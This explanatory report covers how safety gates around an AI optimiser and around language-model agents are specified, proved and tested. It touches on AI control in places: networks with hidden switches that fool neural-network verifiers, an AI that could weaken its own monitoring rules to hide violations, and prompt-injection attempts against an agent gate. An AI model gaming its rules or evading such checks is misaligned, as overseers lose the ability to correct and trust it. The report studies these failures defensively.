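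The other range, 24.8% to 34.2%, is for PDDL, a language that describes a starting situation, the available actions and a goal so that a planning program can work out how to reach the goal. The lower figure matches GPT-4o's result in *Planetarium* (2024), by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues. In that benchmark, 96.1% of GPT-4o's outputs were valid PDDL and a planner could solve 94.4% of them, but only 24.8% described the problem in the original text. Checking the syntax, or even checking that a planner could find a solution, would have caught few of the errors.

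Neither range measures how often specifications of real gates are wrong. The PDDL figures concern planning problems, and *nl2spec* deals with temporal logic in general, as Dantas and colleagues acknowledge. They also rate the certainty of seven of their nine main findings as very low.

Newer translators avoid syntax errors altogether. Schön and colleagues build a formula from answers to fixed questions, such as whether a robot must never enter a certain place. Four answers are enough for "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2". On a benchmark about a mine rover, their translator made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best fine-tuned language model they tested. But a well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning, and Schön and colleagues point out that a translator's accuracy can only be estimated. A translator that uses fixed questions also can't produce formulas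 those questions don't cover.

R3 shows how small such an error can be. The correct formula is G(trip → (¬permit W reset)). Without the G, it applies only to the first step of the trace. The vessel doesn't trip at that step, so the formula is true whatever happens later, and a gate that let every command through after a trip would pass the check.

Having a person review the formulas, the usual suggestion, is harder than it looks, though human help clearly improved the translations in *nl2spec*. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic (for System Validation)*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people with varying experience of formal methods whether sets of STL constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. On average, participants were right 45% of the time, and they tended to approve specifications that were wrong.

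It is probably better to show reviewers traces. For the faulty R3, a tool could display a trip at step 3 and an optimiser command at step 4, and ask whether the gate should allow the command. An operator who doesn't know temporal logic could answer. The method finds only errors that show up in the displayed traces, so it works best when a program picks traces on which two plausible versions of the formula give different results.

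Specification errors will probably cause a growing share of failures, because proofs are getting faster to produce. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes companies that train AI systems to verify software in hours or days, where experts would need years. Someone still has to write the specification, and designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people use the software.

### Proofs that succeed for an empty reason

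If the first part of an "if … then" formula is never true in the model, the formula is vacuously true and holds whatever the gate does.

Suppose the vessel's transmitter reports pressure in bar, but a programmer defines "high" as a reading above 8,000, which is 80 bar expressed in kilopascals. No reading ever reaches that value, so "high" is always false and R1, G(high → ¬permit_close), holds on every trace. The model checker would therefore report success for a gate that passed closing commands at 99 bar, just as it would for a correct gate.

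The engineers can detect this by replacing the second part of the formula with "false" and running the checker again. The new formula, G(high → false), means that the reading never exceeds the limit. This is untrue in a sensible model, so the checker should quickly find a trace in which the pressure climbs past 80 bar. If it finds none, the first proof was vacuous.

Vacuous proofs are common enough to justify the extra run. In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001), Beer, Ben-David and colleagues reported that typically 20% of formulas were trivially true in the first verification runs on a new hardware design at IBM. In their experience, a trivially true formula always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The figure is old and comes from chips, but unit errors and mistyped signal names are no less likely in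 a gate.

Contradictory assumptions are worse, because they can make several proofs vacuous at once. To prove R4, the vessel's engineers assumed that an operator eventually resets the gate after every trip. Suppose a colleague modelling an unstaffed night shift adds the assumption that nobody ever presses reset. Each assumption is reasonable alone, but no trace that contains a trip can satisfy both, and the checker ignores traces that violate its assumptions. It will then "prove" R3 and R4, and it would also "prove" that the relief valve never needs to open. Asking the checker for one trace that includes a trip and meets all the assumptions exposes the conflict.

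### Temporal formulas that the gate doesn't use

Some systems express their rules in temporal logic but don't use that logic when they make decisions. *SafeOrchestrate* (Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for smart homes, greenhouses and industrial equipment. A language model turns a user's goal into an LTL-style formula, and the system links each predicate to a sensor or a device command. It then removes the temporal operators, leaving rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action", which it evaluates against a single snapshot of the sensors. Ashfaq and colleagues are open about this and don't claim correctness over a whole trace, but a buyer who saw only the formulas could easily assume that the system guarantees it.

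The prototype doesn't handle "until", so an engineer would have to reduce R3 to a condition on the present moment, such as (trip ∧ ¬reset) → ¬permit. Because "trip" is true only at the step where the gate trips, this condition doesn't rule out a permit at later steps, even if there has been no reset.

| Step | Event | Snapshot rule | R3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The reading reaches 90 bar and the gate trips | Blocks optimiser commands | Blocks optimiser commands |
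| 2 | The reading falls to 78 bar | No restriction | Blocks optimiser commands |
| 3 | The optimiser proposes closing an outlet | Command passes | Command blocked |
| 4 | An operator presses reset | No restriction | No restriction |

R2 becomes "if the reading is 90 bar or more, open the relief valve", which is sensible but omits the two-second limit. The prototype also evaluates each goal only once each time something invokes it, so another program would have to trigger the check every half second. The result is worst for R4. Without its temporal operators, G(trip → F production) becomes trip → production, which SafeOrchestrate's procedure would turn into an instruction to start production whenever the gate trips.

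As a second check, a solver tests whether the proposed action is consistent with all the current rules for that goal. In one example, a first rule starts a conveyor belt when a robot arm holds an item, and a second forbids this when a sensor detects an obstacle. If both conditions are true, the solver finds the conflict and the belt stays still. But the prototype skips the solver for any rule that triggers several actions at once, so if the first rule also switched on a warning light, the belt would start despite the obstacle.

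In simulated tests, SafeOrchestrate took every required action. Its command sequences fully matched the expected ones on all tasks but one, where it scored 92%, while a language model with direct access to the devices scored as low as 13%. These are good results for following instructions, but they provide little evidence about blocking dangerous actions, because the tests ran with no safety constraints.

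A gate can still rely on a snapshot if the current state includes the relevant history. The vessel's engineers could store a variable called "tripped", which a trip sets and a reset clears, and enforce tripped → ¬permit. This gives the same result as R3 because the variable replaces the automaton's "waiting" state. The engineers then have to prove that the program sets and clears the variable correctly, and that its value survives a restart of the controller.

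### Arithmetic on the real processor

Most proofs about neural networks concern a network that computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For instance, the common 32-bit format rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216. A program that calculates (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 therefore gets 0, while one that calculates (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gets 1. Different processors and software libraries can order the same sum differently.

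In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier correctly bounds a network's exact output, from practical soundness, where it correctly bounds the output the deployed program produces. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently as a result. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such networks.

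These networks were designed to deceive. Rounding errors are usually tiny, so if the vessel's engineers trained their own pressure estimator, they could allow for rounding by proving a slightly tighter limit than they need, such as 0.4 bar instead of 0.5 bar. That margin would not protect them from a supplier who had hidden a switch in the network, because the switch can turn a minute rounding difference into a large change in output. A gate that assumes nothing about the network is a better defence in that case, and its arithmetic is simple enough to do in whole numbers, for instance in hundredths of a bar.

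The order of the arithmetic depends on compilers, libraries and processors that the gate's engineers rarely control. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) introduces a report on whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure AI runs on, which is a much larger job than verifying one gate.

### Changes in the plant

A premise can become false even if the gate's program and the optimiser stay the same. If the plant switches to a new feedstock and the pressure can then rise at 5 bar/s, the 90 bar trip point is too high.

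One option is to monitor the assumptions at run time. At 4 bar/s or less, the pressure can't rise by more than 2 bar between readings, so the gate can trip on any larger rise. If the fast rise starts at 70 bar, the next reading is 72.5 bar, and the pressure reaches at most 82.5 bar by the time the relief valve is open. But if the fast rise starts just below 90 bar, the monitor detects it too late to keep the pressure below 100 bar.

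Measurement noise makes this harder. If each reading can be wrong by 0.3 bar, a permissible rise of 2 bar can look like 2.6 bar. A monitor that tripped at 2 bar would cause false blocks, while one that waited for more than 2.6 bar could miss the 2.5 bar rise in the example. Monitoring works better for premises that fail gradually. A corroding relief valve may take 1.7 s to open this year and 1.9 s next year, and the plant can replace it before its opening time exceeds 2 s.

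The other reply is to adopt a more conservative premise, such as the 6 bar/s that lowers the trip point to 85 bar. If the engineers allow for 8 bar/s, the trip point falls to 80 bar, and R1's restrictions can no longer prevent a trip. Each more conservative premise reduces production, and no calculation determines where the engineers should stop.

The two replies work best together. If the trip point is designed for 6 bar/s and an alarm sounds for anything clearly above 4 bar/s, there is a range in which the original premise is false but the vessel is still safe. An alarm in that range gives the engineers time to find out what has changed. Such a range is much harder to create for a camera-based gate, because nobody has a formula for how unfamiliar an image can be before the network fails.

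### Letting an AI revise the specification

A specification can also go out of date. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) gives the example of a hospital monitor that requires staff to record an intervention within a set time after a low-oxygen alert. If staffing or sensors change, the monitor may start reporting constant violations. The violations alone don't show whether the rule no longer fits the ward or care has got worse. An AI system could propose a new rule based on recent data, but a system that is free to rewrite its own rules can make violations disappear by weakening the rules.

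In Lanotte's design, an AI system only proposes revisions, and a conventional program called the governor decides whether to activate them. The designer sets a protected core of triggers and responses that no revision may remove, and sets the permitted range for time limits and success rates. After each proposal the governor collects new cases, so the AI system can't use the same data to propose a revision and to justify it.

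Keeping the protected core in the formula does not guarantee that protected alerts get a timely response. Suppose a revised rule requires a timely response to 90% of alerts. In 1,000 alerts, staff respond in time to all 950 routine ones but to only 10 of the 50 protected ones. The rule passes with a 96% success rate, even though staff missed 80% of the protected alerts, which mattered most. The governor therefore has to test the protected alerts separately. In Lanotte's experiments, the AI system caused this failure by ranking revisions on their overall success. The experiments used synthetic data, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often it would.

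Lanotte also requires each obligation to keep the version of the rule under which it arose. Suppose the vessel reads 90 bar and R2 gives the valve 2 s to open. One second later a revision extends the limit to 4 s, and the valve opens after 3 s. This still counts as a violation, because otherwise a revision could erase failures that were already under way.

R2 is a poor candidate for this kind of revision because its time limit comes from the vessel's pressure rating, and operating data could not justify a longer one. Since the protected core doesn't fix time limits, the engineers would have to restrict the permitted range to exactly 2 s. The method is better suited to rules that describe normal operation, such as how soon a maintenance alarm should follow a change in vibration.

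The governor's statistical guarantee covers the cases it has already collected. Extending the guarantee to future cases requires assuming that the process stays stable. There is some reason to doubt this assumption at a plant that has just revised its specification because the process changed.

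## How much can testing establish, and how does it combine with proof?

Testing can show that a gate fails on fewer than 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 demands, and on fewer than 1 in 10,000 if each test is quick. It can't confirm the failure rates that standards set for the most critical functions in continuous use, because the tests would take thousands of years. If proof rules out mistakes in the gate's logic, testing still has to cover the sensors, the valves and the proof's assumptions.

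### How many failure-free trials are enough?

Suppose the vessel's engineers test R2 by sending the gate a reading above 90 bar n times, and the relief valve opens in time on every occasion. If the function fails on each demand with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the engineers need enough trials that a function as bad as p would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

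(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 the right-hand side is 298.07, so the engineers need 299 trials. For small values of p, n is close to 3/p. The upper limits of the SIL bands for low-demand functions give these figures:

| Failure probability to rule out | Upper limit of | Failure-free trials |
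| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | SIL 2 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | SIL 3 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | SIL 4 | 29,956 |

At ten minutes a trial, 299 trials take about 50 hours. The 29,956 trials would take seven months and probably wear out several valves. If the engineers waited for real demands instead, at one every two years, 299 would take 598 years. These totals apply only if no trial fails. A plan that allows for one failure needs 473 trials to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100.

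### Rates per hour

R1 is in constant use, so its SIL limits are hourly rates. If the failure rate is a constant λ per hour, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to about 5% when t is 3/λ. The upper limit of SIL 4 is 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, so testing to that limit would take 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, without a failure. Even the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ would take about 340 years.

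*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability required of aircraft software. It considers a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this requirement would fail once every 10 billion hours on average, so observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

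The two NASA researchers also examined ways around the problem. In one, developers fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. According to the fitted curve, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

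Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one execution in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on about 3 executions in a trillion. At one execution a second, that is roughly 10⁻⁸ failures an hour. If the failures are not independent, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything up to about 1%.

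Different versions of a program should not be assumed to fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Testing could not have confirmed independence at the required level either, because if the versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely record no joint failure. A gate that takes a vote among three neural networks has the same weakness, since all three may misclassify the same foggy images.

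### Prior belief and the limits of a clean record

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an engineer starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. It shows that an engineer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000.

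A strong claim after a short test therefore depends mostly on what the engineer believed beforehand. An engineer who has tested a system for only a thousand hours can justify giving it an even chance of running for a million hours without failure only if they essentially believed this before the test. A good track record adds less than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded on all ten previous projects, the same kind of calculation gives an 11 in 12 chance that it will succeed on the next.

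Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In tests of a command and control system, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Littlewood and Strigini did not think proof solved the problem. A proof can contain a mistake, in which case the real failure rate could be anything, and it applies only to a description of the system and its surroundings, not to the system itself. They thought proof might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such case. The proved software on line 14 of the Paris metro, in which the supplier reported no bugs, suggests that such cases now exist, and the vessel's three-mode gate is simpler than that software.

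Their practical advice was to design plants that do not need extremely reliable software. They cite draft guidance for the British nuclear industry that barred safety cases from assuming software failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. That is about the lowest failure rate that direct testing can reasonably demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508-3 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but Part 7 of the standard acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

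A requirement as strict as 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour is defensible because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the failure-free formula to cars. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

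A fleet that does have fatal crashes needs far more driving to measure its death rate. If that rate is near the human one, estimating it to within 20% requires about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths over that distance. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common. Under 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to compare a fleet with the reported human rate, although Google's cars had already been in crashes with injuries by then.

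The same formula applies to a car and to the vessel's relief valve, and in both cases, the safer the system is, the longer it takes to show that it is safe.

### Independent trials, a representative sample and an unchanged system

These figures are the best case, because they depend on three premises that learned systems often violate.

The trials have to be independent. Suppose a camera-based gate always misses people in fog, and fog occurs on one day in 20. Its true failure probability is 5%. If the engineers run 100 trials on each of three days, they effectively have only three trials, because all the trials on a given day share the same weather. There is an 86% chance that none of the days is foggy, in which case the 300 successes would seem to show a failure probability below 1%.

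The test sample has to be representative of real use. A relief valve that sticks after months without moving would pass 299 tests in a single week. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to convert a result from one environment to another. According to the National Academies, an imaging system trained at a university hospital can have higher error rates at a hospital with many military veterans or rural patients, because cases that were rare in training become common.

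Finally, the system must stay the same throughout the test. Fixing a fault can introduce a worse one, so engineers need a new run of successes after each fix. They also need one after retraining. If a company retrains a learned gate every month, one installation collects about 730 hours with each version, and a record with no failures then shows only that the failure rate is below 0.4% per hour. With 1,000 installations running the same version, the limit falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band.

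A conventional gate makes this last premise easier to defend. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, suggest that a car's overall accident rate could stay roughly constant while its neural networks change, if simpler safety systems without machine learning prevent most accidents. They treat this as a first approximation because new networks also change the situations the safety systems have to handle, just as a retrained optimiser can change them on the vessel.

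### Faster tests and rare events

Accelerated testing works well when real demands are rare and each test is short. Butler and Finelli calculate the expected test time for their aircraft requirement, assuming each test takes 0.1 s. A system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives one input a month needs 16 days. They warn that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that someone also has to check each answer.

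R2 is a good candidate. A computer that simulated one trip every 0.1 s could run 29,956 trips in 50 minutes. But these trials would test only the gate's program, because the transmitter and valve would be simulated. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that as computers made such testing easier, other doubts became more important, such as whether the test equipment can be trusted and whether the program that checks each result judges it correctly.

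Rare-event simulation saves more time by concentrating on dangerous conditions. Suppose a surge in the vessel's feed accompanies 1 demand in 10,000. The engineers simulate 1,000 demands that all include a surge, and the pressure exceeds 100 bar in 20 of them. They multiply this 2% failure rate by 1/10,000, the fraction of real demands that include a surge, and estimate 2 surge-related failures per million demands. Ordinary simulation would need about 500,000 runs to produce one such failure.

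This estimate covers only failures during surges. If the engineers also ran 1,000 demands without a surge and saw no failures, they could conclude only that the failure probability in those conditions was below about 0.3%, a bound 1,500 times the surge estimate. Rare-event simulation is therefore good at measuring dangers that someone has already thought of. It also needs a reliable figure for how often surges occur, and a simulator that behaves like the plant. The National Academies use "sim-to-real shift" to describe the mismatch when a learned system is trained on simulated data and then used on real data.

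### Giving credit for earlier evidence

A proof can reduce the amount of testing needed if it gives engineers good reason to expect success. Zhao and colleagues show how to make this reduction without assuming too much. An assessor states one belief, such as 90% confidence that a car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than a human driver's. The method then uses the least favourable of all the detailed sets of beliefs consistent with that statement.

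In the driving example, the worst case is that the car is either exactly 100 times better than a human or only just worse than one. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the car is better puts the odds at 9 to 1, and they have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Each mile without a death is slightly more likely for the better car, so it raises the odds. They reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles without a death, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who starts only 10% confident needs 476 million.

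The same calculation applies to the vessel. If the engineers are 90% confident that R2 fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000, they need 76 successful trials to be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 100. If they are only 10% confident, they need 517. The 95% here is the assessor's degree of belief about this gate, whereas in the classical formula it means that a gate failing on 1 in 100 demands or more would pass the tests at most 5% of the time.

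The weak point is the justification for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues mention simulation, and verification of a car's simple safety systems, as possible grounds. A proof would strongly support confidence in the gate's logic, but the 90% has to cover the valve and the transmitter too. The calculation would give the same reduction in testing even if an engineer had chosen 90% to make the test programme affordable.

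### Field data

Products in service can accumulate far more hours than any test programme. If the 30 million operating hours that Exida suggests for prior use passed with no dangerous failures, they would support an upper limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, the highest rate SIL 3 allows for a function in continuous use.

Field data become available only after people have been exposed to the risk, and they support the claim only if users notice and report failures. A relief valve that has seized unnoticed will have no recorded failure until someone tests it or it fails to open when required.

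### Adding proof and measurement together

Suppose the engineers have proved that the gate's program is correct. The proof establishes that the vessel stays below 100 bar if the transmitter and valve work and the assumptions hold. A failure therefore requires faulty hardware or a false assumption. If the hardware fails on 0.5% of demands and the assumptions fail on 1%, then

probability of failure ≤ 0.5% + 1% = 1.5%

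The sum is an upper bound whether or not the two kinds of failure are independent. It assumes that the vessel bursts on every demand where an assumption is false. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this as a conservative estimate. In practice some of those demands would end safely, for instance because the pressure rose too fast but from a low starting point.

The SIL 2 limit is 1%, so the function does not meet it even though its logic has no errors. Better valves would not be enough, because assumption failures alone account for the full 1%. The engineers would do better to lower the trip point so that the proof covers faster rises in pressure. If that cut assumption failures to 0.3%, the bound would be 0.8%, within the SIL 2 band.

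The engineers also need data for both inputs. Showing with 95% confidence that the hardware fails on fewer than 0.5% of demands takes 598 failure-free tests. Showing with the same confidence that the assumptions fail on fewer than 1% of demands takes 299 demands on which someone checks the assumptions and finds that they hold. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the engineers can be only 90% confident in the sum of the two unless they collect more data.

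The 1% could mean that an unusual feedstock breaks the 4 bar/s assumption on 1 demand in 100. It could also mean that there is a 1% chance the engineers have misjudged the plant, in which case the assumption could be false on every demand. The bound averaged over many plants is the same in both cases. But in the second case, most plants are fine and a few have almost no protection, and good results at one plant are little evidence about another.

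A mistake in the proof would belong to that second kind. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice, including proof, supports a "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no faults. Such practice does not directly support any particular failure rate. Engineers could add a third term to the sum for the chance that the proof is wrong, but its value would be largely a guess because nobody systematically records how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

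### Safety cases

A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The National Academies point to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case template from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, built from claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is something like a test result or a proof, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones until each has its own evidence. The template distinguishes seven families of evidence, including formal methods, empirical results, operational data and expert judgement, and a claim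 can draw on several at once.

For R2, such a case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | When to renew it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program signals the valve at every reading of 90 bar or more | Proof about the source code, with tests on the real controller | The program, compiler or controller changes |
| The transmitter and valve fail on fewer than 0.5% of demands | 598 failure-free tests, or service records | The plant changes the parts or their maintenance |
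| Pressure rises by at most 4 bar/s | Physical calculation, checked against plant records | The feedstock, pipework or optimiser changes |
| Demands occur at most once every two years | Operating logs | The optimiser changes |
| Keeping the pressure below 100 bar prevents the vessel from bursting | Pressure rating, inspections and expert review | Inspectors find corrosion or damage |

The sum above is the argument that connects the first three rows to the main claim. It also shows an assessor where the case is weakest.

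Lee and colleagues argue that AI makes regular renewal of the safety case essential, partly because an outside supplier may change a model without warning the company that uses it. They propose software that updates it as new test and monitoring results come in. This would help with the logs, but a program that imports new pressure readings can't determine whether the old assumption was reasonable.

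What to prove and what to measure depends on the system's design. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only for systems designed with it in mind, and that reliability calculations need few components with simple interactions. A gate in its own controller, with its own transmitter, fits both conditions much better than one built into the optimiser.

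Gates for software agents can divide the evidence in a similar way. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a gate that issues a single-use token for each action it approves, and tools that refuse any action without one. A checker examined all 291 reachable states of a small model and found none in which an action bypassed the gate. To show that the checker could detect faults, Soni also ran it on deliberately broken models, and it found the error in each.

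That check doesn't show that the gate approves the right actions. Soni made 432 attempts to get a language model to act on malicious instructions, and the gate blocked them all. Under the failure-free formula, this puts the success rate of such attacks below about 0.7%, with 95% confidence. Soni was testing Soni's own system, and the 0.7% bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same source. Unlike the vessel's pressure, an attacker can search for weaknesses in the gate and, after finding one method that works, use it every time.

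## How does formal compliance differ from benchmark performance?

Formal compliance means that a gate follows its specified rules in every run its formal model allows, while a benchmark score is an average over chosen cases. A gate can therefore be fully compliant but useless, and one with a near-perfect score can still break its most important rule. The clearest evidence on how the two measures relate comes from conventional software. Studies of gates on language-model agents are newer and smaller, and some of their results are easy to misread.

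### What each claim covers

Let M be the set of runs a model allows, A the assumptions and φ the specification. Compliance means that

for every run σ in M, if σ satisfies A, then σ satisfies φ.

A benchmark has n cases, and sᵢ is 1 if the system handles case i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

A single run that violates the specification makes a claim of formal compliance false, whereas a single failure in a benchmark of 10,000 cases lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points.

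Two very bad gates for the vessel illustrate this. The engineers replay 10,000 recorded proposals from the optimiser, none of which followed a trip. Ten are commands to reduce outflow while the reading is above 80 bar, which R1 forbids. The gate should pass the other 9,990.

| Gate | R1 and R3 | Score on all 10,000 cases | Score on the ten forbidden commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks everything | Satisfied in every run | 0.1% | 100% |
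| Passes everything | Violated whenever the optimiser proposes a forbidden command | 99.9% | 0% |

The first gate satisfies R1 and R3, which only require it to refuse commands. R4 requires production to resume after a trip, but it may not rule out this gate either, because a vessel that never runs may never trip. The gate's flaw shows up immediately in the benchmark.

The second gate scores 99.9% even though it is wrong in every case that R1 was written for, because those cases are rare in the test. A third gate could get the same score by blocking ten harmless commands and making no other mistake. It might well satisfy R1, but the score alone doesn't distinguish it from the gate that passes everything.

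A test can still refute a compliance claim. If the real gate lets a forbidden command through, either its program differs from the model or an assumption is false. But a perfect score doesn't establish compliance, and supporting a lower failure rate takes more failure-free cases.

Compliance also doesn't show which of two compliant gates is better for the plant. A gate that blocks every closing command above 40 bar satisfies R1 as fully as one that starts blocking at 80 bar. To compare them, the engineers have to measure false blocks and lost production.

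### Conventional systems examined both ways

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system from the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises pilots to climb or descend. Its developers tested it in many simulated encounters. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out the positions and speeds at which each piece of advice is safe. They proved the result with a theorem prover and compared it with the advice the system gave. In some cases, that advice was unsafe under the theorem's assumptions.

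In the theorem described in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), the aircraft start in a state where the current advice is safe. A cycle then repeats any number of times. In each cycle, the system either keeps its advice or gives new advice that passes the safety condition, the aircraft receiving the advice accelerates, and both aircraft move. The theorem rules out a collision in every such sequence, under assumptions such as a limit on the pilot's reaction time. The proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022).

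Simulated encounters usually reflect how often situations occur in real traffic, so a rare combination of positions may hardly ever come up. The proof covers every combination, however rare, which helps explain why it found problems that simulation had missed. But because it doesn't account for how often each combination occurs, it doesn't show how many flights the unsafe advice would affect. Estimating that requires the traffic frequencies that simulations use.

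Most of the C compiler CompCert has a machine-checked proof that it preserves a program's meaning, and testing has supported that proof. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), compiled randomly generated C programs with several compilers, including CompCert, and compared what the compiled programs did. In three years they found more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. In CompCert, they found bugs in the unverified parts but none in the verified passes, even after about six processor-years of testing.

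One of CompCert's problems came from its formal model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The compiler could therefore produce an invalid instruction without contradicting the proof. A gate's proof could have the same flaw if its model of a valve controller left out the largest value the controller accepts.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three distributed systems that had machine-checked proofs. They found 16 through testing and code review, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were in the code that connects the verified part to the network, disk or user, the others were in specifications and verification tools, and none was in the verified protocols.

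The compiler and distributed-system results suggest that once the vessel's gate has a proof, the code that reads the transmitter and the code that signals the relief valve should get more testing than the three-mode logic between them.

None of these systems was learned from data. ACAS X comes closest, because a computer calculated its advice by optimisation, but the computer used a written model of how aircraft move. The results are therefore good evidence for proofs about hand-written gates but provide little evidence for proofs about neural networks.

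### Hand-written gates on an airline agent

For language-model agents, researchers have mostly measured how a gate changes benchmark scores. They often use τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to look up and change records. A run succeeds if the final database matches the correct one.

Reddy and colleagues used its 50 airline tasks. With no gates, 78% of the failures they observed left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. They then added four gates, which check whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the rules, whether the number of passengers stays the same, and whether the agent has read a record before changing it. If a gate rejects an action, the agent receives a reason and can try something else.

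With GPT-4o mini, a low-cost model, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs in each condition. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 4.0 to 21.2 percentage points. A second set of 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain. Consistency improved more. The estimated chance of succeeding at a task five times in a row rose from 8.0% to 26.0%.

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. The success rate in those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change in the other 24 was small enough to be due to chance.

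The audit of individual gates is more useful to a buyer than the overall gain. It counts a block as false if the benchmark's correct solution includes the blocked action. It also covers a fifth gate, for basic-economy tickets, that was not in the final set. The last column shows the percentage-point change in success when the researchers removed one gate from the set of five.

| Gate | Precision | Correct blocks | False blocks | All blocks | Change on removal |
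| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellation | 100% | 161 | 0 | 161 | −2 |
| Passenger count | 100% | 9 | 0 | 9 | +4 |
| Basic economy | 83% | 15 | 3 | 18 | +6 |
| Read before change | 78% | 70 | 20 | 90 | +3 |
| Baggage | 5% | 2 | 40 | 42 | +3 |

The baggage gate follows its written rule, but the rule is wrong for most of the cases it blocks. High precision doesn't guarantee that a gate helps. The passenger gate made no false blocks, yet success rose by 4 points without it. The rise could be chance, or agents may have handled the gate's rejections badly.

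Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for almost all of the 12-point improvement. The gate did make most of the correct blocks, but removing it reduced performance by only 2 points, which is weak support for their conclusion.

The gates also made performance worse on some tasks. With GPT-5.2, overall success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but it fell on three tasks in which gates had blocked something. In the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. That drop could be due to chance, though a coding mistake in the gates had blocked corrected requests that the tools would have accepted.

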